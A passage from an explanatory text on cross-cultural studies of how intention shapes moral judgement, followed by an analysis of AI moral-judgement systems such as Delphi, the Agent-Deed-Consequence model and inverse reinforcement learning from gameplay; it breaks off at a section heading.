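In a second set of stories, a man always hits another man on purpose, but his reasons vary. He may be defending himself, or the other man may be blocking his way to a bucket he needs to put out a fire. He may have a history of mental illness, or he may mistake two people playing for a fight and try to break it up. He may also believe, unlike the rest of his community, that hitting a weak person to toughen him up is praiseworthy.

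Self-defence and the fire greatly reduced blame in virtually every society, including Yasawa. The odds of a severe verdict were 25 times higher for the other stories than for these two. In Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, people thought the man who defended himself deserved praise. Mental illness and the mistaken rescue were strong excuses in those two places but no excuse on Yasawa.

No society excused the man who wanted to toughen someone up. He arguably meant well, so a system that gave credit for any benevolent motive would have disagreed with participants in all ten societies. Barrett and colleagues take this result as a hint that some belief in objective moral standards may be close to universal.

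The researchers conclude that a strong hypothesis, that people everywhere take reasons for acting into account in most moral judgements, is false. Their findings are consistent with a weaker one, that reasons play some part in every society. They did not design the study to explain the differences between societies, and they offer only conjectures. One is that courts in large societies may have developed elaborate rules about intention because strangers need explicit standards of evidence to settle disputes.

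### Accidents and failed attempts in Fiji

A successful theft combines a bad intention with a bad outcome. To find out which matters more, researchers can compare an accident, where only the outcome is bad, with a failed attempt, where only the intention is. McNamara, Willard and colleagues (2019), in *Weighing Outcome vs. Intent Across Societies*, made this comparison with 151 Yasawans, 219 Fijians of Indian descent and 561 Canadians and Americans. They used six kinds of wrong and adapted the details. The forbidden food, for example, was shark for Yasawans and pork for a North American character who keeps kosher.

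The North Americans judged failed attempts about half a point worse than accidents on a five-point scale, and the Indo-Fijians judged them 0.85 points worse. The Yasawans instead judged accidents 0.20 points worse than failed attempts. They also thought accidents deserved slightly more punishment, but McNamara and colleagues advise caution about that difference, which was on the edge of significance. The Yasawans still took intention into account, judging deliberate, successful wrongs worse than accidents by 0.29 points for badness and 0.39 for punishment.

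Both Fijian groups live under the same national institutions, rely on their families and think of people in terms of their relationships. If an interdependent model of agency were enough to make people care less about intention, the Indo-Fijians should have resembled the Yasawans. McNamara and colleagues point instead to a norm found among the Yasawans but not the Indo-Fijians, who don't share the Yasawan view that a person's thoughts are private. Anthropologists call this norm opacity of mind, the idea that people cannot know what others are thinking, or should not speculate about it.

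One check in the experiment complicates this account. The stories said explicitly what the man knew and wanted, but when asked whether he had acted on purpose or by accident, Yasawans rated the accidents near the middle of the scale, more than a point less accidental than the other groups did. McNamara and colleagues mention that Yasawans may be reluctant to believe in pure accidents, since people there sometimes attribute illness or death to sorcery by someone in the community. Some of the extra blame may therefore come from doubt that the act was an accident. A designer who saw only the verdicts and lowered the moral weight of intention for Yasawans would be correcting the wrong part of the model.

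In a second experiment, McNamara and colleagues tried to change how much people attended to thoughts. Before each story, 72 Yasawans and 132 Canadian students listed either thoughts or actions that God would or would not want from them, and said whether God might reward or punish them for these. The Yasawans also did this for their ancestors' spirits. After listing thoughts rather than actions, Yasawans judged failed attempts 0.76 of a point worse and almost a full point more deserving of punishment. Their verdicts on accidents did not measurably change. They now thought failed attempts deserved more punishment than accidents, though the difference in how bad they judged the two was not statistically significant. The Canadians' verdicts hardly changed.

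McNamara and colleagues suggest that Yasawans usually think less about intentions, and that the task made them think about intentions more. But the task also raised the possibility that God punishes bad thoughts, which gives people a reason to condemn failed attempts as well as reminding them that others have minds. Asking Yasawans about God's opinion had made no significant difference in the first experiment, but those questions were not about punishment for thoughts. On either explanation, the Yasawans could use intentions when judging, and a few minutes' reflection changed how much they did so, which means a single measurement may not describe even the same person a day later.

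### Opaque minds and strict liability

Norms of mental opacity are common in the Pacific and occur elsewhere. *Kinship intensity and the use of mental states in moral judgment* (Curtin, Barrett and colleagues, 2020) describes fieldwork among the Bosavi of Papua New Guinea, where adults correct children who mention what someone feels. If a child says that another child is sad, the adult points out that the other child is crying. Since the children need correcting, they evidently do infer feelings. In many societies with these norms, people may punish those who gossip about others' intentions.

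Curtin and colleagues think that opacity norms reduce how often people reason about minds at all. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (Barrett and Saxe, 2021) draws on work by the anthropologist Alan Rumsey, who interprets these norms differently. The Ku Waru of highland Papua New Guinea say that only God can know why someone committed an offence, and in legal disputes they almost never attribute a particular thought to anyone. But Ku Waru parents and children talk about lying and deceit much more than comparable North American families do. Rumsey thinks people call minds opaque because others may hide what they want, so one shouldn't take a stated intention on trust. Someone with this view of the evidence may care a great deal about intentions and still refuse to excuse a man just because he says he made a mistake.

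Curtin and colleagues also looked for evidence of strict liability, which means holding people responsible for an outcome whatever they intended. They searched ethnographies of 146 societies and found enough information to classify 38. Strict liability was clearly present in 16 of these, absent in 12 and intermediate or uncertain in 10. Among the Suku of Congo, for instance, a killer's side owed two slaves whether the death was premeditated or accidental. In an intermediate case from Albania, two men were examining a revolver they did not know was loaded when it went off and killed one of them. The other was guilty of murder by local custom, but because of the circumstances he only had to make a payment.

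These counts have large gaps. Curtin and colleagues had no usable information for 108 societies. Three quarters of the cases of strict liability concerned deaths, and a society that demands payment for every death may still forgive a man who breaks a pot by accident.

They attribute strict liability to kinship. Suppose a man from one clan kills a man from another. His clan insists that it was an accident, the victim's clan insists that it was murder, and nobody in the area is neutral. If everyone accepts a rule based only on the death, the clans can settle on compensation without agreeing about what the killer was thinking. People in dense kin networks may also have less to gain from inferring one another's thoughts, because they can already predict much of what a person will do from that person's obligations and relationships.

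To test this, Curtin and colleagues scored societies for features such as clans, cousin marriage and extended family households. Among the classified societies, those with more intensive kinship had somewhat higher odds of strict liability, but the estimate was so imprecise that the true relationship could easily have been zero or negative. The data from the ten societies offered better support. Curtin and colleagues report that kinship explains a substantial part of the variation in how much people there rely on intentions.

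However, each society has only one kinship score, so that test compares ten cases however many people answered the questions. Los Angeles differs from a Himba settlement in schooling, wealth and courts as well as kinship. The Indo-Fijians are another difficulty, since they depend on strong family networks and still judged failed attempts much worse than accidents. Curtin and colleagues could reply that their theory concerns institutions such as clans more than family closeness. To test that, researchers would need to compare more communities with close families but no clans.

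### Whether the answers are comparable

In a 2016 blog post, *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, the anthropologist and cognitive scientist Dan Sperber argued that the numbers from the ten societies do not support any interesting conclusion. He doubted that words such as "bad", "on purpose" and "punishment" mean nearly the same thing everywhere, or that people understood the task in the same way. He noted that the Yasawans judged every story equally mildly. He thought it more plausible that they saw pointing to the middle of the scale as the proper way to answer than that they had no view about poisoning a well.

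He also thought the researchers had neglected local knowledge. The theft story is about strangers, which is unrealistic on an island where nearly everyone knows each other. Earlier research on Yasawa had found that villagers find stealing from an expensive tourist resort more acceptable than stealing from someone they know.

Barrett replied in the comments under Sperber's post that experienced ethnographers had helped to design and translate the stories at each site, and that where people called an act bad, they also tended to say that the man deserved punishment and would lose his reputation. This makes it likely that they were judging him morally and not just regretting what had happened. But Barrett conceded that some, much or even all of the variation might come from how people interpreted the stories. Another commenter, Thom Scott-Phillips, asked how the paper could then claim confidently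 that moral judgements themselves vary, which seems a fair criticism of its title.

Related studies give a better answer to the point about the scale. In *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015) asked 237 people, 49 of them Yasawans, to judge seven harmful acts, including rape, wife-beating and bribing a witness. On average, 95 per cent of participants called each act bad or extremely bad, and nobody found more than one acceptable. So Yasawans are willing to use the negative end of a five-point scale. McNamara and colleagues' participants on Yasawa also distinguished accidents from deliberate wrongs, and both from harmless acts.

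"Very bad" may not mean the same thing on Yasawa as in Los Angeles. McNamara and colleagues warn that differences in raw scores between societies may reflect different habits of answering. Comparisons within a society are safer because the same people use the same scale for both stories. The Yasawans' tendency to judge accidents worse than failed attempts, and the Indo-Fijians' opposite tendency, are therefore more informative than the finding that one group's average verdict is harsher than another's.

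Sperber had a stronger case about food. Barrett reported in his reply that people in Los Angeles considered eating dog meat more or less neutral, whether or not the eater knew what it was, while the Hadza thought it bad to eat snake either way. Intention made little difference in Los Angeles because people saw little to blame anyone for, and among the Hadza because they blamed even those who did not know what they were eating. Unless people consider an act wrong, a small gap between their judgments of the deliberate and accidental versions does not show that they give intention little weight.

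Sperber wanted anthropologists in different places to start from shared questions, such as whether people judge some harms differently when they are accidental. He wanted them to answer these questions with detailed fieldwork and experiments suited to each place. He named Rita Astuti and Maurice Bloch among the few who do such work.

### Incest and a broken bucket

Astuti and Bloch have lived for long periods in three regions of Madagascar. People there believe that incest brings disaster, including failed crops, capsized canoes and the deaths of children. Astuti and Bloch (2015) explain in *The causal cognition of wrong doing* that the disaster comes even if the couple did not know they were related. It also strikes innocent people, and the whole community has to help with the dangerous and expensive rituals that put things right. An observer who studied only incest might conclude that the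 Malagasy do not care about intentions.

Astuti and Bloch then asked people about a neighbour who breaks someone's bucket. She has to replace it whether she stumbled over it or kicked it. If she stumbled, she apologizes and offers a new one, but if she kicked it, there will be a fight, and the village assembly may make her pay something extra. People made a similar distinction about killing a neighbour's chicken. Someone who does it by mistake apologizes and hands over one of her own, and nobody needs to call the assembly.

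Taboos inherited from ancestors fall in between. If a man breaks one of the taboos about hunting turtles, his canoe will never catch another turtle, whatever he knew or intended. But young children who break a taboo suffer nothing, because they do not understand what taboos are. Astuti also told 15 adults about an abandoned baby whose adoptive family knew nothing of his birth father's food taboo. Twelve of them said the taboo would not affect him when he grew up, because he did not know about it.

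People care about intention when assigning blame, even for incest. Astuti and Bloch told some people about a brother and sister who were separated at birth, met as adults and slept together. The listeners said the siblings were not at fault, but that misfortune would still fall on their families. They were much harsher about young people who ignore their elders' warnings and start a relationship with someone they know to be kin.

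The evidence comes mostly from conversation and long acquaintance, and Astuti and Bloch say it cannot be turned into statistics. A few clear cases are enough to support their main point. People may answer a question about incest by thinking about the couple's guilt or about the danger to everyone else, and intention matters only to the guilt. A researcher who asks "how bad was it?" and records a number cannot tell which the person had in mind.

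### Differences within each society

Barrett and Saxe (2021) use the Malagasy case in a broader argument against ranking cultures by how much they care about intentions. Barrett had led the study of ten societies, and Rebecca Saxe is a neuroscientist who studies how people reason about minds. They accept that cultures differ, but argue that people everywhere consider mental states in some situations and disregard them in others, and that most of the variation is between situations within a society. They find no society in which people always disregard mental states. The Gikuyu of Kenya, for example, traditionally treated murder and manslaughter alike, but they prize honesty, generosity and courage, qualities of a person's mind and character.

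Americans, whom this literature usually places at the other extreme, also ignore intentions at times. A driver who didn't notice the speed limit still gets a ticket. The owner of a wild animal is liable for the injuries it causes, however careful she was. In one experiment that Barrett and Saxe describe, American participants judged a truck driver who injured a cyclist after hitting a nail in the road that he could not have foreseen. They held him more liable if the truck was carrying dangerous chemicals.

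Barrett and Saxe also cite estimates from the ten-society study's statistical model of how much variation came from each source. The interaction of society with intention, or how much the effect of intention differs between societies, had a variance of 0.26. The interaction of story with intention had almost the same variance, 0.25. The interaction of society with story had a variance of 0.638, which Barrett and Saxe describe as about twice as much. They conclude that the context matters much more than a society's average regard for intention.

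The comparison is weaker than it looks because the largest figure reflects how bad each society thinks each act is, with the deliberate and accidental versions taken together. A society could condemn poisoning severely and theft mildly while giving intention the same weight in both. The three-way interaction is more relevant because it measures how much the weight of intention depends on the particular pairing of society and wrong. Barrett and colleagues estimated its variance at 0.23 in a separate model and called it modest. Figures from separate models are not strictly comparable, but these suggest that the weight of intention varies about as much with the society, with the type of wrong and with the pairing of the two. That supports Barrett and Saxe's case against a single ranking, but it doesn't make the average differences between societies unimportant.

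They also suggest that intentions matter less when the accused is a group or when the act seems dangerous in itself. American law often holds companies liable for injuries that nobody in the company intended or could have foreseen, much as a clan may be liable for a killing by one member. As for dangerous acts, people who depend on scarce water may think that nobody should put anything in a well without being certain it is safe. They may excuse reasonable mistakes as readily as Americans do but consider this mistake unreasonable. In that case, the two groups would differ in the standard of care they expect, not in the weight they give to intention.

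The purpose of the judgement also matters. Village courts among the Enga of Papua New Guinea mainly try to restore peace, and they arrange compensation for accidents and first offences without asking about intent. They hand serious or repeated offenders over to the formal courts, which require evidence of intent. American civil law similarly distinguishes compensatory damages, which repay the victim, from punitive damages, which express outrage at what the offender did. If software is to give verdicts, someone must therefore specify whether a verdict is for repairing harm or assigning blame before deciding how much intention counts.

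### One weight per culture or several

A system loses information when it gives each culture a single weight for intention. In an invented example, researchers use a five-point scale to measure how much more severely people judge a deliberate wrong than an accidental one. They test three types of wrong in a town and a village. The average gap is 0.9 points in the town and 0.3 in the village, and the system uses these averages for every case.

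| Type of wrong | Town: actual gap | Town: predicted gap | Village: actual gap | Village: predicted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Poisoned well | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Forbidden food | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

The system's predictions are wrong by 0.4 of a point on average. For the town, it predicts only half the leniency that people would show a woman who picks up the wrong bag. It also predicts some leniency for someone who unknowingly ate the forbidden food, when people there would show none. In the village's judgments about the well, intention counts for twice as much as the system predicts.

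The designer could add the same correction for each type of wrong in both places, but this reduces the average error only to 0.3. The theft correction has to suit both a town where intention matters enormously and a village where it barely matters, so the system predicts a gap of 1.35 for theft in the town and 0.75 in the village. It also predicts that villagers will judge someone who eats the forbidden food by accident more harshly than someone who eats it on purpose. Only weights that depend on the combination of place and type of wrong can reproduce the table. A fixed formula for scoring intention, which some designers of moral machines use, would do worse than any of these because it gives the town and the village the same weight.

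Separate weights fit this table perfectly because the system has six weights to match six gaps. Real data are noisier. The study of ten societies had 40 combinations of society and story. Its 322 participants heard four stories each, so each combination had about 32 responses on average, or 16 for each level of intent. Estimates from so few people will often be wrong by chance. Statisticians usually estimate every combination but pull the poorly measured ones towards the averages for their society and type of wrong. A designer who does the same will need new data for every community and every kind of wrong the system is meant to judge. For a community nobody has studied, she will have only averages from other communities.

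## Building motive into a moral machine: Delphi and the Agent-Deed-Consequence model

The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle built Delphi, a model of everyday moral judgement, by collecting a large number of human verdicts and training a program to imitate them. For the Agent-Deed-Consequence model, the ethicist Veljko Dubljević and his colleagues instead decided in advance which features of a situation matter and wrote a rule for combining them. Both models can take motive into account, and both rely on what people say about described situations rather than on how they behave.

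### Where Delphi's judgements came from

Visitors to Delphi's website typed in a situation and received a short verdict. Delphi judged "helping a friend" to be good and "helping a friend spread fake news" to be bad. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) reports that the public submitted more than four million queries.

Delphi's training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contains 1.7 million judgements assembled from four existing datasets (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*). About 1.5 million of them come from Social Chemistry, a collection of rules of thumb about everyday life. The others cover short stories about good and bad conduct, offensive social media posts, and clear-cut ethical cases. The people who supplied the judgements were mostly educated, white crowdworkers (people paid to do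 small tasks online) in the United States.

The situations have a narrow origin too. In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) traced many of them to Reddit, especially a forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. Delphi therefore learned mainly from disputes that English-speaking internet users thought worth posting, with verdicts from American crowdworkers.

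Jiang and colleagues started from a version of T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters, that already had extra training in common-sense questions. They then trained it on the Norm Bank. If s is a situation and j the judgement a crowdworker gave, training of this kind typically adjusts the model to make the following sum as small as possible:

−Σ log p(j | s)

Here p(j | s) is the probability that the model assigns to that judgement, and the sum runs over all the examples. The loss shrinks as the model assigns higher probabilities to the crowdworkers' answers. For a new situation, Delphi produces a label (good, bad or a matter of personal discretion) and a short phrase such as "it is rude". It can also output agreement or disagreement with a statement.

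The formula has no term for motive. Delphi goes from the description to the verdict without first inferring a motive, so a motive can affect the verdict only if the description mentions or suggests one. Some training examples mention motives, because the dataset of short stories includes what the characters intended.

Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi on 1,000 cases that were not in its training data and asked three crowdworkers to assess each answer. By majority vote, they accepted 92.8 per cent of the answers. GPT-3, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, scored 60.2 per cent without examples in its prompt and 82.8 per cent with some, while GPT-4 scored 79.5 per cent without examples. Neither GPT model was trained on the Norm Bank, so Delphi's lead mainly reflects its training on the same kind of question. The assessors also came from the same online marketplace as the people who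 supplied the original judgements, so the 92.8 per cent measures agreement with one population.

### A bear, a child and a reason

In Jiang and colleagues' best-known example, Delphi labels "killing a bear" wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. It also labels exploding a nuclear bomb to save one's child wrong, so it doesn't simply approve of anything done for a child.

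They tested this ability more systematically by writing 259 situations in which extra details change a simple act. Delphi was 16.1 percentage points more accurate than GPT-3 on these. When a detail made people's judgements more or less favourable, Delphi's verdict always moved in the same direction, and by the same amount in 74.5 per cent of cases.

These results show that Delphi responds to reasons, but not that it responds to motives. The phrase "to save a child" gives the person's motive for killing the bear, but it also implies that a child was in danger and that killing the bear might save a life. Someone who cared only about consequences would give the same three verdicts as someone who cared only about motives. A researcher could separate the two by describing a bear that is attacking a child and a hunter who shoots it because he wants its skin. The child would benefit just as before,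 so any change in the verdict would come from the motive.

### Good reasons for terrible acts

Delphi also made mistakes that people rarely make. Jiang and colleagues report that it had trouble with queries such as "performing genocide if it creates jobs" and "mass genocide for greater good". People seldom post about such trade-offs, so the Norm Bank had few examples of them. It had many examples of a good purpose excusing a minor wrong, and Delphi may have extended that pattern to acts that no purpose could excuse. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes a milder example from the researchers, who say that being in a hurry should never make it acceptable to run a red light.

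An article from the Carnegie Council, an ethics organization, reports that visitors to Delphi's website soon elicited racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts from the system. Within days the website had a disclaimer, and shortly afterwards visitors had to accept terms and conditions before asking anything. The article also reports that Delphi classified spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay but spending $15 billion as wasteful.

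Small changes in wording could change Delphi's verdict. According to Nautilus, a science magazine, Delphi called becoming a robot "bad" but becoming a cyborg "acceptable". Jiang and colleagues measured this sensitivity with 8,094 statements that combined 38 human rights with 213 kinds of people, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected the right in 1.3 per cent of cases, most often for poor, homeless and lower-class people. When the statements said that people *should* have the right, the error rate fell to 0.2 per cent. Part of that drop may be reasonable, because "people from North Korea have the right to" can be read as a claim about North Korean law. But a designer still can't tell which phrasing shows the model's real view of poor people, if it has one.

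Delphi's verdicts reflected some cultural differences. It classified greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam. But it classified eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there find it unclean and offensive. Jiang and colleagues cite other research in which Delphi's judgments agreed less with those of people from non-English-speaking countries. If people there give intention less weight, as some did in the study of ten societies, a model trained on American verdicts will tend to excuse accidents that they would not.

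The researchers tried two remedies. For the first, Delphi+, they took about 78,000 queries from the website, many of them about race, gender and other social identities, and paid crowdworkers to correct the answers. This extra training lowered the error rate on the rights statements from 1.3 to 0.7 per cent.

The second, DelphiHYBRID, breaks a situation into parts and judges each one. For "mass genocide in order to achieve a greater good", it judges the genocide and the greater good separately. It then applies ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". Finally, it discards judgements that conflict with the rest and takes a majority vote. In this example, it discards the favourable judgement of the greater good and reaches a negative verdict. DelphiHYBRID was 3.7 points more accurate than Delphi on difficult queries from the website and 2 points less accurate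 on ordinary ones.

Unlike the original Delphi, DelphiHYBRID also makes explicit guesses about motive, using COMET, a separate program trained on 1.33 million pieces of common-sense knowledge. Given a person who kills a bear, COMET suggests that he wanted to protect himself. This guess reflects a prior about which motives are likely, so it may be sensible for hikers in Montana but poor for a region where most people who kill bears are poachers.

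### Whether a crowd's verdict carries authority

Talat and colleagues call such models "unsafe at any accuracy" because what most people think is not necessarily right. In a famous contest to guess the weight of an ox, the average guess came very close to the truth, which was possible because the ox had a weight that anyone could check. Talat and colleagues argue that morality has no comparable answer for a crowd's guesses to approach. In parts of Europe, most people hold prejudices against Roma, and a model that learned from them could accurately reproduce those prejudices.

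They also reject the claim that Delphi merely describes people's views. They think that calling an act wrong is prescriptive, whatever data the speaker relies on. This makes it harder to justify Jiang and colleagues' praise for the Norm Bank's diversity. Conflicting opinions in the data are useful for describing a population's morals, but a model that has to tell people what is right cannot follow all of them at once.

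Finally, they argue that moral views change through disagreement, as views on slavery and homosexuality did. People can argue with a neighbour who condemns them and ask for her reasons, but they can't do this with Delphi, and none of the crowdworkers whose answers it combines is responsible for its verdict.

In the 2025 version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues reply that they release the Norm Bank as a record of particular people's judgements without endorsing them, and that Delphi is not ready to be an authoritative guide to daily life. They accept that people disagree about morality, but cite research from law, anthropology, psychology and philosophy as evidence that moral systems have important similarities. To correct shared prejudices, they appeal to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 looking for patterns in many people's judgements of particular cases. He later added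 that principles of justice should in turn correct those judgements.

The reply about similarities misses part of the objection. In Talat and colleagues' example of prejudice against Roma, people agree and are wrong, so more agreement would not help. The appeal to Rawls is more relevant, but it raises the question of who chooses the principles. Jiang and colleagues defend learning from a crowd partly on the grounds that it limits the influence of researchers' own values. In DelphiHYBRID, the researchers chose Gert's rules themselves, though they say this was a demonstration and that other rules would work too. In Delphi+, they chose which topics needed correcting, and crowdworkers again supplied the verdicts.

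Talat and colleagues go too far when they say that producing moral judgements is prescriptive in any context. A pollster who predicts that most Americans will disapprove of a policy hasn't condemned it. Delphi could have avoided some of the confusion by answering "most of our annotators would call this wrong". Whether such an answer is only a description depends largely on how people use it. Jiang and colleagues count among Delphi's successes its use by other researchers to steer characters in a text game away from harmful actions, and their own use of it to pick the most moral of several possible sentences for a story. In those uses, the annotators' judgements determine what happens, so they no longer serve only as a description.

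### Scoring agent, deed and consequences

Dubljević's model asks three questions about a situation: whether the agent's character and intentions are good, whether the deed is right in itself, and whether the consequences are good. These correspond to three traditions in moral philosophy, namely virtue ethics, deontology and consequentialism. Dubljević, Sattler and Racine (2018), in *Deciphering moral intuition*, write the model's predictions as formulas such as

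[A+], [D−] and [C+] = [MJ+]

A, D and C stand for agent, deed and consequences, and MJ for the overall moral judgement. In this case a good person does a bad thing with good results, and the judgement is favourable. They give two more formulas. In one, a good agent and deed make up for bad consequences, and in the other, a good deed and consequences make up for a bad agent. In all three, the judgement seems to match the majority of the elements, but they say only that people "may be more likely" to forgive the bad element.

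They tested the model with two stories. In the first, a man steps on a bloody needle, and a doctor suspects he has syphilis. He has either been loyal to his wife or cheated on her. He either tells her the truth about the doctor's suspicion or lies, and then either he is healthy or they are both ill. In the second story, a jewel thief hijacks a small plane. One passenger, a martial arts instructor, wants either to protect innocent people or to keep the stolen jewels. He either calms the thief or cripples him with a blow to the neck, and the others on board either survive or die.

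Each story has eight versions. In the first experiment, 525 people rated all eight versions of the syphilis story. In the second, 786 people each rated one version of each story, so the results could not have come from people comparing versions. Dubljević and colleagues recruited both groups through Amazon Mechanical Turk, the marketplace that also supplied Delphi's crowdworkers. Participants rated how morally acceptable the man's conduct was on a scale from 1 to 10.

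| | Syphilis, first experiment | Syphilis, second experiment | Hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score when all three elements are bad | 1.74 | 1.12 | 4.56 |
| Added by a better agent | 1.86 | 2.05 | 0.50 |
| Added by a better deed | 4.44 | 4.17 | 1.46 |
| Added by better consequences | 0.55 | 1.21 | 2.93 |

The predicted rating is the figure in the top row plus the amount for each good element. If the instructor wants the jewels, cripples the thief, and everyone else survives, the predicted rating is 4.56 + 2.93, or 7.49. If he does the same thing to protect the passengers, his better motive adds 0.50, which brings the rating to 7.99. If he acts to protect the passengers but they die, the rating falls to 5.06. In this story, a good outcome raises the predicted rating nearly six times as much as a good motive.

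All three elements affected the ratings in both stories, as the model predicts. But the simple formula above gets one case in the syphilis story wrong. A loyal husband who lies, and who then turns out to be healthy, is a good agent who does a bad deed with good consequences. His predicted rating is 1.74 + 1.86 + 0.55, or 4.15, well below the middle of the scale, and in the second experiment it is 4.38. The simple formula implies that people will judge him favourably, but on average they did not.

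Only the hijacking story varies a motive in the sense used here. The syphilis story varies the man's past conduct, which is better evidence of his character than of why he lied this time. We can't tell whether the agent matters less in the hijacking story because motive counts for less than character or because lives are at stake.

Adding fixed amounts for the agent and the deed also treats the two as independent, when people revise their opinion of someone based on what he does. In early interviews, several participants doubted the loyal husband once they learned that he had lied, and suggested that he might have stayed faithful only because he had no opportunity to cheat. Similarly, in the ratings for the case where the couple turned out to be ill, his loyalty added about 2.3 points if he had told the truth but only 1.1 if he had lied.

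The weights differed between participants too. Dubljević and colleagues measured how much each person generally cared about intentions, duties and consequences. In the hijacking story, survival added about 3.9 points for people whose concern with consequences was one standard deviation above average, and about 2 points for those one standard deviation below. Age, sex, education and social status made no significant difference. The researchers didn't examine culture, so the weights might be different in Fiji or Namibia.

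### Finding a mistaken assumption

If a designer suspects that the Agent-Deed-Consequence model gives benevolent motives more credit than a particular community would, she can look up the figure, which is half a point for the hijacking. She can then repeat the experiment in that community and replace the number if it is wrong. The model's predictions are specific enough to be proven wrong, as the case of the lying husband shows.

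Delphi has no such number. The weight it gives to motive depends on billions of parameters and on judgements scattered through the Norm Bank. Researchers can request the data through a form on the Jiang, Hwang and colleagues GitHub page, but reading it would not reveal how much credit Delphi gives a benevolent motive. To find out, they would have to test the model with pairs of cases that differ only in motive. They would find the mistake about left hands in India only if someone thought to ask about it. Retraining can correct the errors researchers discover, but it may leave others that nobody has tested for.

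However, the Agent-Deed-Consequence model has hidden assumptions of its own, because someone has to decide whether the agent gets a plus or a minus. A student who works hard out of duty to her parents could get a plus in one town and a minus in another, where people admire only students who love their subject, and the formula doesn't show the reason for either sign. It also contains no list of motives, no prior and no link from motive to action. It covers only the last of the four places where context enters, the moral weight, so the motive has to come from something else.

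Delphi has an advantage when moral weight varies with both the place and the type of wrong, as it did in the study of ten societies. It takes in the whole description, so it could in principle learn these differences if it had verdicts from each place. The Agent-Deed-Consequence model already needed different weights for its two stories, and a designer who keeps adding weights will eventually need almost as many human judgements as Delphi did.

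### Both models since 2025

The abstract of the 2021 Delphi paper describes teaching machines a "moral sense", while the abstract of the 2025 journal version makes the more modest claim that Delphi predicts the moral judgements of American participants. Jiang and colleagues now want data from a much wider range of people, ideally worldwide. They point to research on pluralistic alignment, which tries to represent the values of many groups instead of combining them into one verdict.

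Researchers at North Carolina State University, where Dubljević works, produced a mathematical formula and a set of decision trees for including his model in AI programs. The university illustrates the idea with a nurse who lies to a demanding patient so that she can treat someone in more urgent need. Shipman (2025) reports on an October 2025 paper in which Daniel Shussett and Dubljević express the model in deontic logic, a formal language for obligation and permission, for use in smart cities. Shussett explains in AlphaGalileo's *How to Make ‘Smart City’ Technologies Behave Ethically* that this logic covers what ought to happen as well as what is true, so a program can act on it.

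Talat and colleagues' objection applies here too. The abstract of Dubljević's talk in the UNC Philosophy Department's *Ethics Around the Table* (2019) presents the model as both a description of moral judgement and a guide to it. The experiments support only the description. Translating their results into a language of obligation doesn't show that a benevolent motive should count for half a point.

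*Cooperative behavior in the workplace* applies the Agent-Deed-Consequence model to colleagues, and *Morality on the road* applies it to everyday driving, where the deed is whether a driver obeys the traffic rules. *Goodness behind a wheel* uses realistic traffic simulations and argues that splitting moral judgement into separate components makes it easier to program. Dubljević has a $587,425 grant from the US National Science Foundation for work on ethical guidance for AI, including self-driving cars. NC State lists the grant as running until March 2027.

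A self-driving car using the Agent-Deed-Consequence model would need other software to infer people's motives. In an article from NC State, Dubljević criticizes designers who consider only how many people a crash would kill. He imagines a car that has to hit either a pedestrian or a vehicle with five people in it, and asks, what if the five are terrorists exploiting the car's programming? Suppose, with invented numbers, that one vehicle in a million carries terrorists, and that the software recognizes 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other vehicles. By Bayes' rule, a flagged vehicle would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing terrorists, so the car could apply the moral rule perfectly and still misjudge almost everyone it flagged.

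## Learning a group's values from its behaviour: the cooking-game experiment

Delphi learned from what crowdworkers wrote about situations. Children also learn morality by watching the people around them, and a team of computer scientists and psychologists has tried to train programs in a similar way. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) recorded White and Latino Americans playing a cooking game in which they could help another player. They trained one program on each group's play, and the program trained on the group that shared more also favoured sharing more. The University of Washington (2025) publicly presented the study as evidence that AI could learn cultural values by observing human behaviour.

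Behaviour can be useful evidence of a group's values because people don't always do what they tell researchers is right. But a recording of someone helping doesn't show why she helped, so it isn't clear what the programs learned.

### From behaviour back to rewards

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation a program can be in. The program then tries different actions and gradually settles on a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, that earns a high total reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and infers the rewards that would explain it. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines it as modelling another agent's preferences from its observed behaviour, which saves the programmer from writing the rewards by hand. Baker and colleagues' maze model also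 reasoned from behaviour, but it chose among a few possible goals, whereas the program here can adjust how much reward it assigns to every feature of a situation.

The method needs an assumption about how people's wants lead to their actions. The usual one is the exponential rule that NIPE applied to routes on a map:

P(a) = exp(β × V(a)) / Σ exp(β × V(b))

V(a) is the value of action a, meaning the total reward a person can expect if she takes it and carries on from there. The sum runs over every action b open to her. As before, β measures how closely her choices follow these values. Suppose she can either cook an onion or share it, and sharing is worth one unit less to her. She shares 27 per cent of the time if β is 1, but less than 1 per cent of the time if β is 5. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) calls such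 a person noisily rational, because she makes mistakes but makes serious ones less often.

Oliveira and colleagues describe each moment of the game with 18 numbers, such as the player's position relative to the stove and whether there is an onion in the pot. A small neural network turns these numbers into a reward. At first its rewards are arbitrary. A second program learns to play in a way that earns as much reward as possible. The researchers' software then raises the reward for situations that people reached more often than the program did, and lowers it for situations they reached less often. The cycle repeats until the program plays much as the people did.

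### Sharing onions in an unfair kitchen

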